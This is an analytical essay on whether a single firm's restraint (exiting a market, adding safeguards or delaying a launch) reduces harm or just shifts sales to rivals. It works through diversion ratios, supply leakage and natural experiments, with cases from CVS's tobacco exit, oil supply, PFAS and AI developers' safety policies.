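# When One Careful Firm Holds Back: Does Unilateral Restraint Reduce Harm or Cede the Market?

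## What it means for one firm to hold back

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, dropped its promise to pause development alone if its safety measures fell behind. It argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that a pause by one developer "could result in a world that is less safe". Nine months later the company delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks anyway, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Whether either decision was wise depends on whether the harm shrinks when one firm stops selling something harmful, or the customers go to a firm that takes less care. Many other industries have faced this question.

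Unilateral restraint means that one firm stops, restricts or delays a profitable activity because of the harm it does, when no law or agreement requires its rivals to do the same. The careful firm is the firm that holds back, or that sells the product with more safeguards than its rivals do. "Careful" describes a firm's conduct in one market only, so a supermarket that stops selling cigarettes is careful in the cigarette market even if it still sells beer.

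The definition excludes a firm that closes a failing product line and a firm that obeys a ban. In practice, motives can be mixed. *People over Profits* (McDaniel and Malone, 2014) reports interviews with owners and managers at six American grocery businesses that had stopped selling tobacco. Four of the six gave reasons of health or ethics and four gave business reasons, so at least two had both. The manager of an Ohio chain said that health had played no part. He called cigarettes "a dying category" among his customers and said the space could earn more with something else. His chain's decision does not count as restraint under the strict definition.

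### Four forms of restraint

The simplest way for a firm to hold back is to leave a market. The largest business that McDaniel and Malone studied, a chain of 83 stores, stopped selling tobacco in 2008 because of smoking's effects on health. After such an exit, the firm's customers have to buy the product elsewhere or go without it.

A firm may instead stay in the market and refuse some customers or some uses. Under the access controls in Anthropic's policy, for example, trusted users can get exemptions from filters that block everyone else. Rivals can then gain only the people the firm turns away, though these may well be the people most likely to do damage.

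A firm that sells with safeguards changes its product but still offers it to everyone. In a review of its earlier policy, Anthropic (2026) gave the example of its classifiers, which screen what users type and what the model writes, and block material useful for chemical or biological weapons. The company found that it could run these safeguards unilaterally at a reasonable cost. Safeguards are hard to separate from refusals, since a classifier also blocks certain uses. The effect on competition depends on how many ordinary customers notice the safeguard and dislike it enough to leave.

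A firm that delays still does what it had planned, but later. Anthropic's November decision was a delay, as was an earlier halt of several weeks that Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Delay gives rivals time, and how much this helps them depends on how far behind they were. Six weeks matters a good deal to a competitor two months behind, but little to one two years behind.

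### Three effects it may have

When a firm holds back, rivals may take the sales it gives up. Economists use the term "diversion ratio" for the share of those sales that rivals take. The ratio could easily have been high for the grocers. McDaniel and Malone visited one store from each business and counted between one and three other tobacco sellers within three blocks. If rivals take nearly all the sales and sell with less care, total harm can rise.

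Restraint may also change norms, meaning what other firms think they ought to do or can get away with not doing. The owner of a three-store chain in western New York had discussed dropping cigarettes for several years, but did it only after the 83-store chain had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a deliberate version of this, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He offers no figures and is describing his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible because firms that compete for the same scarce staff have a reason to copy whatever attracts them.

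Or regulators may act. A firm that has stopped selling a product shows legislators that stopping is possible, and it may come to want a limit that binds every competitor. The owner of a small New York deli, who had lost income by giving up cigarettes, told McDaniel and Malone that he would support a ban on tobacco sales in shops that sell food, because it would let him compete on "an even playing field". But the interviewees split four to three on mandatory rules, and the representative of the 83-store chain, which had also given up a good deal of money, thought each retailer should decide for itself.

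One decision can have all three effects, but over very different lengths of time. A smoker who finds the shelf empty can buy elsewhere the same day. Norms and laws change more slowly. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such frameworks. But in February 2026 Anthropic wrote that discussion of safety at the federal level in the United States had yet to gain "meaningful traction".

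So the answer depends on the length of the period studied. A study that ends after a month will include the lost sales but miss any law that the exit helped bring about. The effects can also work against each other, because a rival that grows by taking on the careful firm's former customers has more money to fight a rule.

Much of the current argument over AI is about this timing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a fear among American developers and policymakers that a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China, and an OpenAI employee's plea for developers to coordinate. The fear concerns the fast effect. Coordination requires one of the slow effects, which must reach rivals before they have used the time the careful firm gave them.

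### What to compare it with

Anyone who claims that restraint reduced harm is comparing what happened when the firm held back with what would have happened if it had carried on. Researchers call the second scenario the counterfactual, and people who argue about restraint often replace it with something easier.

The easiest substitute is the firm's own record, but it can mislead badly. *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) examines 888 sales of polluting industrial plants between 2000 and 2020 and tracks the toxic chemicals each plant released. A sale removed the plant's pollution from the seller's record, but the plant's releases then changed no differently from releases at plants whose owners had kept them. Pollution did not fall at the buyers' or sellers' other plants either. Yet the sellers' ratings for environmental and social conduct rose by about a fifth of a standard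 deviation, and environmental regulators took action against them less often. The buyers tended to face weaker pressure. For example, they were more often privately held and less often covered by rating agencies.

This is an extreme case because the plant keeps running under its new owner, so the sale itself ensures nearly full replacement. By contrast, when a shop stops selling cigarettes, at least some smokers have to walk farther to buy them.

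It is just as wrong to compare the outcome with a world without harm. The fact that people still smoke after a chain has dropped cigarettes doesn't count against the chain if fewer people smoke than would have otherwise.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the firm had stayed in the market, but a natural experiment can sometimes provide a substitute. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines this as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different degrees of exposure. For example, Scotland set a minimum price per unit of alcohol in 2018 and England had no similar policy, so researchers could compare how deaths and hospital admissions moved in the two countries before and after the change. A firm's decision can work in the same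 way when it has more shops in some areas than in others.

In a hypothetical case, a hardware chain stops selling a poisonous paint stripper in the town of Milford. The chain has never had a shop in Ashby, a nearby town of the same size.

| Tins sold per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milford, the chain | 300 | 0 | −300 |
| Milford, other shops | 700 | 840 | +140 |
| Milford, total | 1,000 | 840 | −160 |
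| Ashby, total | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |

If Milford's sales would otherwise have followed the same path as Ashby's, the chain's exit reduced them by 60 tins a month, a fifth of the 300 the chain could claim to have taken off the market. Total sales in Milford fell by 160, to 840. But sales in Ashby fell by 100 over the same period for reasons unrelated to the chain, perhaps because people were already moving to gentler products. With the same decline, Milford would have sold 900 tins had the chain kept trading. The other shops' sales rose by 140, from 700 to 840, but they took over about 210 tins, because their sales would have slipped to 630 if the chain had stayed and every shop had kept its share of the market.

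Ashby is the control group. The calculation, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected town from the change in the affected one. It assumes that the two towns would have changed alike without the exit, which nobody can observe. If Milford had taxed solvents in the same month, the calculation would attribute the effect of the tax to the chain.

Customers who cross from one town to the other also distort the estimate. Suppose 30 of the tins that Milford's people still buy now come from shops in Ashby. Each of these tins counts twice, once as a missing sale in Milford and once as a sign that demand held up in Ashby. The estimate doubles from 60 to 120, even though nobody buys fewer tins as a result.

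The method has a larger problem when restraint works through norms or laws. If the chain's decision shames hardware shops everywhere into dropping the tins, shops in Ashby drop them too, and the method subtracts the effect it should count. Natural experiments are good at measuring lost sales over a few months but much worse at measuring the slower effects. They also suit local shops better than AI models, because developers release models over the internet to most of the world at once, which makes it hard to find a place to use as a comparison, like Ashby.

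### Why the evidence is hard to read

Firms tend to leave a market when leaving costs them little. The three-store chain in New York once sold $20,000 worth of cigarettes a week, but by the time it stopped, it was selling between $200 and $1,000 worth. Its owner admitted that he would probably have reversed the decision if his sales had dropped steeply afterwards.

Large companies do the same. When Johnson & Johnson ended North American sales of its talc-based baby powder in 2020, the product made up only about 0.5% of its US consumer health business, according to ESM Magazine. WHYY's *Johnson & Johnson to stop selling talc-based baby powder in US, Canada* reports that demand was falling and that the company faced nearly 20,000 lawsuits blaming the powder for cancer. The company kept selling the powder in other countries at the time and maintained that it was safe.

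When demand is already falling, a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of a firm's restraint. A control group can correct for that, but we can still learn little from a firm that gives up a dying product about what would happen if a firm gave up a large and growing one, as an AI developer would have to. Cases where stopping cost the firm money are more useful. The 83-store chain estimated its loss at $1 million, and the deli owner said his pay fell by $50,000 a year. Neither had named declining sales as a motive. But McDaniel and Malone studied why the stores stopped and how the public reacted, and they report little about what smokers did next beyond the deli owner's account of one customer who quit.

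When a firm holds back because it expects new laws, its restraint can be mistaken for a cause of those laws. 3M (2022) announced that it would stop making PFAS, a family of very durable chemicals that accumulate in the environment and in human bodies, by the end of 2025. It cited restrictions that European and American regulators were planning, customers who wanted alternatives, and investors' concerns, and it insisted that PFAS "can be safely made and used". By the company's own account, the prospect of regulation helped to bring about the exit, so if strict PFAS laws follow, their passage alone won't show that the exit caused them.

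3M stopped making PFAS on schedule but still expects to use PFAS from other manufacturers in some products, The Minnesota Star Tribune reported in *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026). ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, found about 14,000 products containing PFAS still in 3M's range and could not rule out that the company was buying PFAS it used to make itself.

Firms also tend to evaluate their own decisions. Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), all CVS employees at the time, studied cigarette purchases after the American pharmacy chain stopped selling tobacco, in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy’s Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*. Their employment doesn't make the results wrong, and they disclosed it, used purchase records from an outside market research firm, and went through peer review. But such a study involves many choices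 that can bias the result. They had to decide which states counted as exposed (those where CVS had at least 15% of the market), which served as controls (three states without a CVS), and how long to follow them (eight months). It helps that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined the same event from outside the company, in *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption*, by linking the locations of CVS shops to data on how much adults smoked.

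Anthropic's assessment of its own 2023 policy is harder to check. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis from the research organisation GovAI, agrees that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for later laws. But the order of events cannot show whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have written frameworks without Anthropic's example, and there is no comparison case to settle the question. Anthropic also listed failures, including that its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stricter safeguards would apply, had done little to create agreement about the risks. Such admissions normally deserve more trust than claims of success, because a firm has little reason to invent them, but Anthropic was also using these to explain why it was changing the policy.

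## How to calculate whether a firm's exit reduces harm

The hardware chain in Milford took 60 tins of paint stripper a month off the market, but this may not have reduced harm. If the shops that took over most of its sales didn't advise customers to wear gloves or open windows, more people could have been poisoned than before.

### The basic test

Suppose a careful firm sells q units a year and each does harm h_c on average. The harm can be in hospital visits, tonnes of carbon dioxide or dollars lost, as long as the same unit applies to everyone. When the firm leaves, harm of q × h_c goes with it. But rivals pick up a share D of the lost sales, where D is the diversion ratio, and each of those sales does harm h_r. So:

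change in total harm = q × (D × h_r − h_c)

The exit reduces harm if D × h_r / h_c is below 1. The break-even diversion ratio is h_c / h_r.

Suppose a firm sells 100,000 products that each cause 1 unit of harm, while its rivals' products each cause 1.5. If the firm exits and rivals pick up 60% of its sales, the exit removes 100,000 units of harm and the rivals add 90,000, so total harm falls by 10,000. If they pick up 80%, they add 120,000 and total harm rises by 20,000. Total harm stays the same if they pick up two thirds.

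If rivals do no more harm per sale than the careful firm, its exit reduces harm if even a few of its customers give up the product. "If I don't do it, someone else will" is then a complete excuse only if rivals make every sale the firm gives up. If rivals do twice as much harm per sale, the exit increases harm once they pick up more than half of those sales.

The right h_r is the harm done by the sales that move to rivals, which can differ from the rivals' average because a cautious customer may stay cautious with a more dangerous product. Customers who leave the market may also switch to a harmful substitute. If the 40,000 who leave in the first case switch to one with harm of 0.2 each, they add 8,000 to total harm and reduce the gain from 10,000 to 2,000.

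### Selling with safeguards instead

A firm that worries about harm can also stay and make its product safer. Suppose the firm above could add safeguards that cut its harm per sale from 1 to 0.7, but a fifth of its customers would leave because of them. The table shows the total harm from its 100,000 original customers, wherever they end up.

| Diversion ratio | Carry on as before | Add safeguards | Exit |
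|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100,000 | 65,000 | 45,000 |
| 0.6 | 100,000 | 74,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |

Safeguards do better than exit whenever the firm's new harm per sale is lower than D × h_r, which here means a diversion ratio above about 0.47. The number of customers who leave because they dislike the safeguards doesn't affect this choice. They would have had to leave after an exit too, so the two options differ only in what happens to those who stay. The number does matter when the firm compares safeguards with carrying on as before. At a diversion ratio of 0.8, safeguards reduce harm if fewer than 60% of customers leave.

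The number of customers who move may be small if switching is a nuisance. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what ties customers to an AI provider, such as their chat history and links to other software. It also cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between AI models fairly easily. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which only their owners can offer or license, handled about 80% of the text there, although open models cost far less and performed about 90% as well. Many customers evidently accept much higher prices before they move, but they can't stay with a firm that exits.

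The table assumes that the customers who leave are no more dangerous than those who stay, which is often false. A filter against misuse may lower a firm's harm per sale mainly by driving away the people who misuse the product. In the extreme case, the safeguards don't reduce the harm that any customer does. The 80,000 customers who stay were always causing harm of 0.7 each, and the 20,000 who leave were causing 2.2 each, for a total of 100,000. If 80% of those who leave go to rivals and cause 50% more harm there, they cause 52,800 in total. With the 56,000 from those who stay, total harm rises to 108,800, even though harm from the firm's own customers falls by 44%.

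### Where the diversion ratio comes from

Economists developed the diversion ratio to predict whether a merger would raise prices. If two bakers merge, raising the price of one brand of bread costs them less than before, because some of the customers who leave buy the other brand, which they now also own. Shapiro suggested the name in *Mergers with Differentiated Products* (1995), a speech he gave as a senior economist at the US Department of Justice, and credited Robert Willig with earlier work on the idea. In his definition, the price of Brand A rises by perhaps 10%, and the diversion ratio is the fraction of A's lost sales that Brand B captures.

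Shapiro also offered a shortcut for cases with little data. If Brand A has 25% of the market and Brand B has 15%, and A's customers choose among the remaining brands in proportion to market share, B gets 15/75, or 20%, of the sales A loses. This works tolerably for a merger, where the authority wants to know how many customers go to one particular rival. It is useless for judging an exit, which depends on the share who go to any rival at all, because the shortcut assumes that nobody stops buying and so sets that share at 100%. Shapiro pointed out that the true ratio is lower if some customers buy less overall.

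There are better ways to estimate the diversion ratio, and the simplest uses a price change. If a firm raises its price and sells 1,000 fewer units while its rivals sell 600 more, the ratio is 0.6, provided nothing else affected sales.

Surveys can substitute for missing sales data. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in Britain, asks shoppers what they would do if a store closed. It would prefer to ask about a price rise, but too few people say they would leave over one to give a reliable figure. For example, Kantar Public's *Consumer research to inform the Sainsbury's/Asda merger inquiry* (2019) interviewed shoppers at two of the country's largest supermarket chains.

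In a small survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), about 20% of 69 people who paid for ChatGPT said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by a quarter, and 14.5% said they would stop using AI tools entirely. This gives a rough diversion ratio of 0.58 among those who would leave, but it is based on only 24 people, and saying that one would give up AI is easier than giving it up.

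The third method is to remove a product and track what people buy instead. Conlon and Mortimer did this in a field experiment, removing six top-selling products from vending machines, one or two at a time, and found significant diversion to the products that remained. Researchers can also use a real exit, such as CVS's decision to stop selling cigarettes.

These methods can give different answers even when researchers apply them correctly, as Conlon and Mortimer explain in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (2021). A small price rise drives away only customers who were already close to leaving, while a closure also displaces loyal customers, who may be less willing to stop buying altogether. In a standard car-sales dataset, the share of customers who would stop buying was about 30% lower when they used people's second choices, which correspond to a closure, than when they used small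 price changes.

A gap of that size can change whether an exit reduces harm. Suppose a price study finds that 40% of a firm's lost customers stop buying, so that D is 0.6. If the true figure for a closure is 30% lower, only 28% stop buying and D is 0.72. In the example above, the exit would then raise harm by 8,000 instead of lowering it by 10,000, as the price study implied. For a firm considering safeguards rather than exit, the price study may be the better guide, because only some of its customers would leave.

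Launches provide weaker evidence. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used OpenRouter data to see which AI models lost customers when a new one appeared. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell, but he saw no obvious change in the use of rival models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash took no visible share from any of the models he compared it with and seemed to expand the market.

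Total use of the platform grew about fivefold in the three months Fradkin studied, so rivals could have lost customers to the new models and still have grown. Their growth therefore doesn't show that few customers would go to rivals if one of the new models disappeared. Fradkin also found that popular apps used several models at once, and a developer who already has a second model running can replace the first quickly.

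### When every unit is the same

The diversion ratio suits products that customers can tell apart. Few drivers know or care which country their petrol came from, so when one oil producer cuts its output, the price rises instead of its customers moving to a second choice. At the higher price, other producers pump more and buyers use less. The share of the cut that other producers replace is called leakage, and it depends on how strongly producers and buyers respond to the price.

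Economists measure that response with an elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price rises by 1%. If the supply elasticity of other producers, e_s, is 0.5, they supply 0.5% more when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, e_d, is normally negative because buyers purchase less as the price rises, and |e_d| is the same number without the minus sign.

Now suppose a producer withdraws 1% of world supply and the price rises by x percent. Other producers supply e_s × x percent more, and buyers use |e_d| × x percent less. The price settles when these two responses together fill the gap of 1%. The other producers' part of it is:

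leakage = e_s / (e_s + |e_d|)

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, averaged the published estimates for oil and got a supply elasticity of 0.42 and a demand elasticity of −0.33. With these elasticities, a producer that withdraws 1 million barrels a day from a market of 100 million would raise the price by about 1.3%. Other producers would pump roughly 560,000 barrels a day more and buyers would use 440,000 fewer, so other producers would replace 56% of the withdrawn oil (the leakage rate).

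Leakage reaches 100% only if buyers ignore price completely or other producers will supply any amount at the current price. Prest and colleagues consider both conditions implausible for oil. The second is easier to imagine for software, where serving one more customer can cost almost nothing, so a firm that withdraws a program with many close copies should expect rivals to replace nearly all of what it supplied.

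Leakage takes the place of D in the exit formula. A barrel from Canada's oil sands causes about 650 kg of CO2-equivalent emissions from well to exhaust pipe, and an average barrel causes about 520 kg. With leakage of 57%, leaving one oil-sands barrel in the ground saves 650 − 0.57 × 520, or about 350 kg. If the replacement also comes from oil sands, the saving falls to about 280 kg.

Prest and colleagues varied these inputs in 1.53 million simulations, and emissions fell in nearly 99% of them. The result is so robust partly because one barrel of oil does about as much harm as another. About three quarters of the emissions come from using the oil, whoever pumped it. In a market where rivals' products are several times as harmful, 57% leakage would cause a firm's exit to increase total harm.

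Norway, which pumps about 2% of the world's oil, is a useful case because it could act alone. Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014) modelled a cut in its production in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, using long-run elasticities of 0.5 and −0.5. They estimated leakage through the oil market at 51% if the OPEC countries compete like other producers, and at 55% if OPEC sets its output to maximise its own income.

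Some buyers would also switch from oil to coal and gas, which cancels another 9 or 10% of the cut. After a small adjustment for the energy used to extract the fuels, each tonne of carbon dioxide in the oil that Norway left underground would lower world emissions by 0.35 to 0.38 tonnes, if the elasticities are right. Nobody can check this directly, since there is no way to tell which foreign barrels were pumped because of a Norwegian cut.

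How much of a firm's lost output its rivals replace depends on the length of time as well as the market. Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, used 84 tax reforms to estimate how oil companies respond to taxes on production. They then modelled an additional tax of 20 percentage points in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the model, producers elsewhere replaced 16–37% of the lost oil in the first five years, but 58–82% by the end of the century. Existing wells cannot produce much more when the price rises, but companies eventually find and open new fields. A tax across a group of countries differs from one firm's exit, but a firm's rivals also need time to build factories or hire staff. A study that stops after a few months may therefore find much less replacement than will eventually occur.

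### How rivals respond

The exit formula assumes that rivals change only the number of customers they serve. Shapiro's description of how to assess a merger treats other firms' responses as a separate step, including new prices, changed products and new entrants. These responses can reverse the formula's result for an exit because they affect everything the rivals sell, not only the sales they gained.

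Suppose the rivals in the first example sell 400,000 units before the exit and 460,000 after it. With the careful firm gone, customers have no safer alternative, so the rivals take slightly less care and their harm per sale rises from 1.5 to 1.55. That adds 23,000 units of harm, so the exit increases harm by 13,000 instead of reducing it by 10,000. But weaker competition also lets the rivals charge more. If higher prices make 5% of their 460,000 customers stop buying, harm falls by about 34,500. Competition authorities try to prevent such price rises because customers lose out, but when the product is harmful, higher prices may reduce harm.

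New firms may enter to serve the customers left behind. An entrant has no reputation to protect and may take less care than the established rivals. If so, both D and h_r will be higher than estimates based only on existing firms.

Limits on rivals' capacity can instead lower the diversion ratio. If rivals can supply only 30,000 more units, the ratio cannot exceed 0.3, however many customers want to switch. Fradkin notes that such limits may matter for AI models, which need scarce computing power. But the limits last only until rivals expand, and the exit can help them do so. When a firm stops training AI models, its competitors could hire the engineers and rent the chips it no longer needs.

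A firm that leaves may also lose its influence over the industry's standards. This is a common argument for staying, and it is hard to refute. The rivals in the example do 600,000 units of harm before the exit. If the careful firm could reduce that by 1.7% by staying, it would match the 10,000 units that its exit would prevent. No study is likely to detect such a small effect, so almost any firm could use the argument to justify almost any product. The argument deserves weight when the firm can name a rule or practice that its presence changed. The firm should also count the influence that its exit might have had.

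The formula also assumes that each sale causes separate harm, so it does not fit a catastrophe that would strike all competitors together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents one model of such a catastrophe, in which one developer's restraint achieves 27% of what a common rule would.

### Harm postponed and harm avoided

A firm that delays a product has to consider when its rivals will release competing products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers who delay a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

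Suppose a careful firm's product would cause 1,000 units of harm a month. Its nearest rival is four months behind, and the firm delays its launch for ten months. Nobody can buy the product for the first four months, which prevents 4,000 units of harm. If the rival then attracts 80% of the waiting customers and causes 50% more harm per sale, it causes 1,200 units a month, 200 more than the careful firm would have. Over the last six months of the delay, this adds 1,200 units, so the whole delay prevents 2,800. Launching at the same time as the rival would have reduced harm more. If the rival attracted only 60% of the waiting customers, it would cause 900 units a month, and waiting would continue to reduce harm, though much more slowly than in the first four months. Neither calculation includes harm from customers who stay with the rival after the careful firm launches.

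Even the 4,000 may only be postponed. If people would have used the product every month, as smokers use cigarettes, a four-month gap prevents four months of harm. But if each customer wants to use it only once, most will wait, and the same harm will come later.

In Harold Hotelling's classic economic model of an exhaustible resource such as oil, producers eventually extract everything, and prices affect only the timing. Under that model, a producer that shuts an oil field for five years and then reopens it avoids no emissions in the long run, while one that closes the field for good avoids all of the field's emissions, because other producers would have extracted all their own oil anyway. Prest and colleagues think the model has weak empirical support, and expect some oil to stay in the ground as cheaper energy sources replace it.

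Delaying harm can still help if people use the time to reduce it. Suppose 100,000 customers each buy once, a year later than they would have, and in that year doctors find a better treatment that lowers the harm per sale from 1 to 0.8. The delay reduces total harm by 20,000 units. If nobody finds a way to reduce the harm, the delay only postpones it by a year. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) applies this reasoning to two AI firms in a model where safety improves at a steady rate. The leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses "until either safety or its rival catches up". If the rival is four months behind and safety needs a year to catch up, the pause ends after four months with two thirds of the safety work still to do.

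## When customers stop buying: cigarettes in pharmacies

A cigarette from a pharmacy does the same damage as one from a petrol station. So when CVS stopped selling tobacco in more than 7,800 American shops in September 2014, every lost sale that rivals didn't pick up reduced harm. But smokers had many other places to buy cigarettes. According to *CVS Nixes Tobacco Sales*, a report from the convenience stores' trade association, NACS, convenience stores sold about 86% of the cigarettes bought from food shops, drugstores and general retailers.

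### Why some sales disappear

Many people buy cigarettes without planning to. Phillips, Ahern and colleagues (2022), in *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers*, cite surveys in which 11–30% of cigarette purchases were unplanned, and another in which a quarter of smokers said that seeing a display sometimes led them to buy. Pharmacies that sell tobacco usually keep it in large displays behind the till, and Americans visit a pharmacy about 35 times a year on average. Without the display, a woman who came in for shampoo has to think of cigarettes herself and then make a second stop, and sometimes she won't bother.

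Seeing cigarettes at the till should matter most for people who smoke only on some days. They have few cravings between cigarettes, so the sight of a packet can create one. Daily smokers crave cigarettes throughout the day and will need more by the evening whether or not they see any at the till. By the same reasoning, a firm that stops selling a product should reduce total sales more if people buy it on sight or feel torn about it than if they depend on it or have already decided to buy it.

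### What CVS's researchers measured

Polinski and colleagues used two sets of data. The first came from a panel of households that scan everything they buy, wherever they buy it. The researchers grouped the 8,952 households that had bought cigarettes between June and August 2014 by where they had bought them, then followed them for a year. A household counted as having stopped buying cigarettes if it bought none for six months.

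| Where the household bought cigarettes | Households | Average packs in three months | Stopped | Adjusted rate of stopping (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 13 | 31% | 1.38 (1.06–1.81) |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | 41 | 11% | 0.82 (0.61–1.09) |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | 30 | 19% | 1 |

The last column comes from a Cox model, which compares how quickly households in each group stopped buying cigarettes, after adjusting for differences such as income, education and past purchases. Households that had bought only at CVS stopped at a rate 38% higher than those that had never bought there. Before the adjustment the rate was 144% higher, so most of the raw gap reflects differences in who bought only at CVS. These households were light buyers, and 69% of them had bought cigarettes in just one of the three months. The adjusted figure implies that the exit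 led about 15 of the 185 households to stop, which is a small number to base conclusions on.

As a check, the researchers ran a similar comparison with the previous year. The share of CVS-only households that stopped buying cigarettes rose from 17% to 27%, while the share among all other buyers stayed at 12%. This again suggests an effect, but the estimate is imprecise, with an adjusted ratio of 2.14 and an interval from 1.02 to 4.46.

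Households that also shopped elsewhere (the middle row of the table) bought about three quarters of the cigarettes that CVS sold to the panel. They were no more likely to stop buying cigarettes than people who had never bought them at CVS. They may have cut down, but this analysis could not detect that.

The second dataset covered monthly cigarette sales by state. Polinski and colleagues compared 13 states where CVS was strong with Colorado, Oregon and Washington, where it had no shops, over the 32 months before the exit and the eight months after. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the earlier months and then tests whether sales jumped or dropped at the exit and whether the trend became steeper or flatter. The model allowed for the season, cigarette taxes, state spending on tobacco control and the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people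 on low incomes.

Relative to the three control states, the trend in purchases fell by 0.14 packs per smoker per month (interval 0.06 to 0.22). The shortfall therefore grew each month, reaching about 0.3 packs per smoker in the second month and more than 1 in the eighth. The total was 5.3 packs per smoker. Multiplied by the number of smokers, that gives 95 million packs (39 to 152 million), which the researchers reported as a 1% fall in sales.

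### The diversion ratio these figures imply

If CVS had made 2% of total sales and the total then fell by 1%, half of CVS's sales disappeared and the other half went to rivals. Fox News reported that CVS estimated its share of the American tobacco market at 1.5–2%. That fits the roughly $2 billion of tobacco it sold each year, in a market that Medical Xpress (2014) put at $107.7 billion for 2012.

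CVS sold about 3.4% of all cigarettes in the household panel. Its share must have been higher in the 13 states, which the researchers chose because CVS was strong there, but they don't report it. The table shows the diversion ratio for several possible shares, using the 1% estimate and both ends of its confidence interval.

| CVS's share of cigarette sales | Total sales fall 0.4% | Total sales fall 1% | Total sales fall 1.6% |
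|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.73 | 0.33 | below 0 |
| 2% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3% | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 4% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A ratio below zero means that total sales fell by more than CVS had been selling. That could happen only if the exit also led people who bought elsewhere to buy less.

The 1% and the 95 million packs can't both be right. If 95 million packs were 1% of sales, the 13 states would have bought 9.5 billion packs in eight months. The whole country bought about 8.4 billion per eight months in 2017, based on the annual total in *Why Can't Drugstores Quit Cigarettes?* (Wahba, 2019). Sales had been falling, but not nearly fast enough to explain the difference. A smoker who smokes 14 cigarettes a day, the average among daily smokers in the survey that Phillips and colleagues used, buys about 170 packs in eight months, so 5.3 packs would be about 3% of that smoker's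 purchases.

A fall of 3% is hard to believe. With 1.5–2% of the market, CVS would have sold roughly 125 to 170 million packs in eight months across the 47 states where it operated. A drop of 95 million packs in 13 of those states would mean that nearly all of its customers there quit smoking instead of buying elsewhere, or that many people who had never bought cigarettes at CVS also cut down.

### Problems with the estimate

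The timing does not fit the impulse-purchase explanation. If smokers bought less because they no longer saw a display, sales should have dropped at once, in September 2014. The model instead estimated an immediate rise of 0.52 packs per smoker per month, with an interval from −0.12 to 1.15. Polinski and colleagues left this rise out of their total because it was not statistically significant, but that does not mean it was zero. Including it adds back about 4.2 packs over the eight months and shrinks the total fall from 5.3 packs per smoker to about 1.2, or 0.7% of the 170. With this smaller fall, if CVS had 3% of sales in these states, rivals picked up about three quarters of the sales it gave up. That figure is so uncertain that rivals could easily have replaced all of them.

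A decline that builds over months looks more like the effect of a campaign, or of states diverging for unrelated reasons. CVS did run a campaign, which the paper's introduction describes as "a high-profile media and advertising campaign" to encourage people to quit, although the discussion section says the authors knew of no specific cessation efforts at the time. Two federal agencies also ran national campaigns that year, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, but these are less of a problem because they reached the control states too. CVS's advertising was presumably concentrated in places where it had shops. If the advertising worked, the company deserves credit, but another firm that only stopped selling cigarettes should not expect the same result.

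Purchase data are also an imperfect measure of smoking. The state data covered drugstores, supermarkets, petrol stations and similar shops but not specialist tobacconists, so a smoker who switched to a tobacconist would look like one who had quit. The household panel avoids this problem if people scan everything they buy, but someone who buys no cigarettes for six months may not have quit for good. *CVS' No-Smokes Decision Decreased Tobacco Sales in Chains Across the US*, from the news site Sustainable Brands, reports that sales of nicotine patches rose by 4% in the first month and then returned to their earlier level, which suggests that any rise in quitting was brief.

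CVS funded the research, took part in the design and analysis, and had to approve the paper. The problems above could all have arisen without bad faith, but the decision to leave out the jump made the company's policy look much more effective.

### What independent researchers found

Three studies by people outside the company point to a smaller effect. *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020), by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), compared smokers' answers to telephone surveys before the exit with answers from the two years after it. Attempts to quit rose by 2.2% (interval 0.1% to 4.3%) in counties with many CVS shops, compared with counties that had none. The effect was larger in cities and absent in rural areas. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption*, had put the increase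 at 1.1 percentage points. Neither version found any change in how many smokers smoked daily. Over half of American tobacco users try to quit each year, but fewer than one in ten succeed, according to *Ending the Sale of Tobacco in California Pharmacies* (Gordon, Corelli and colleagues, 2026).

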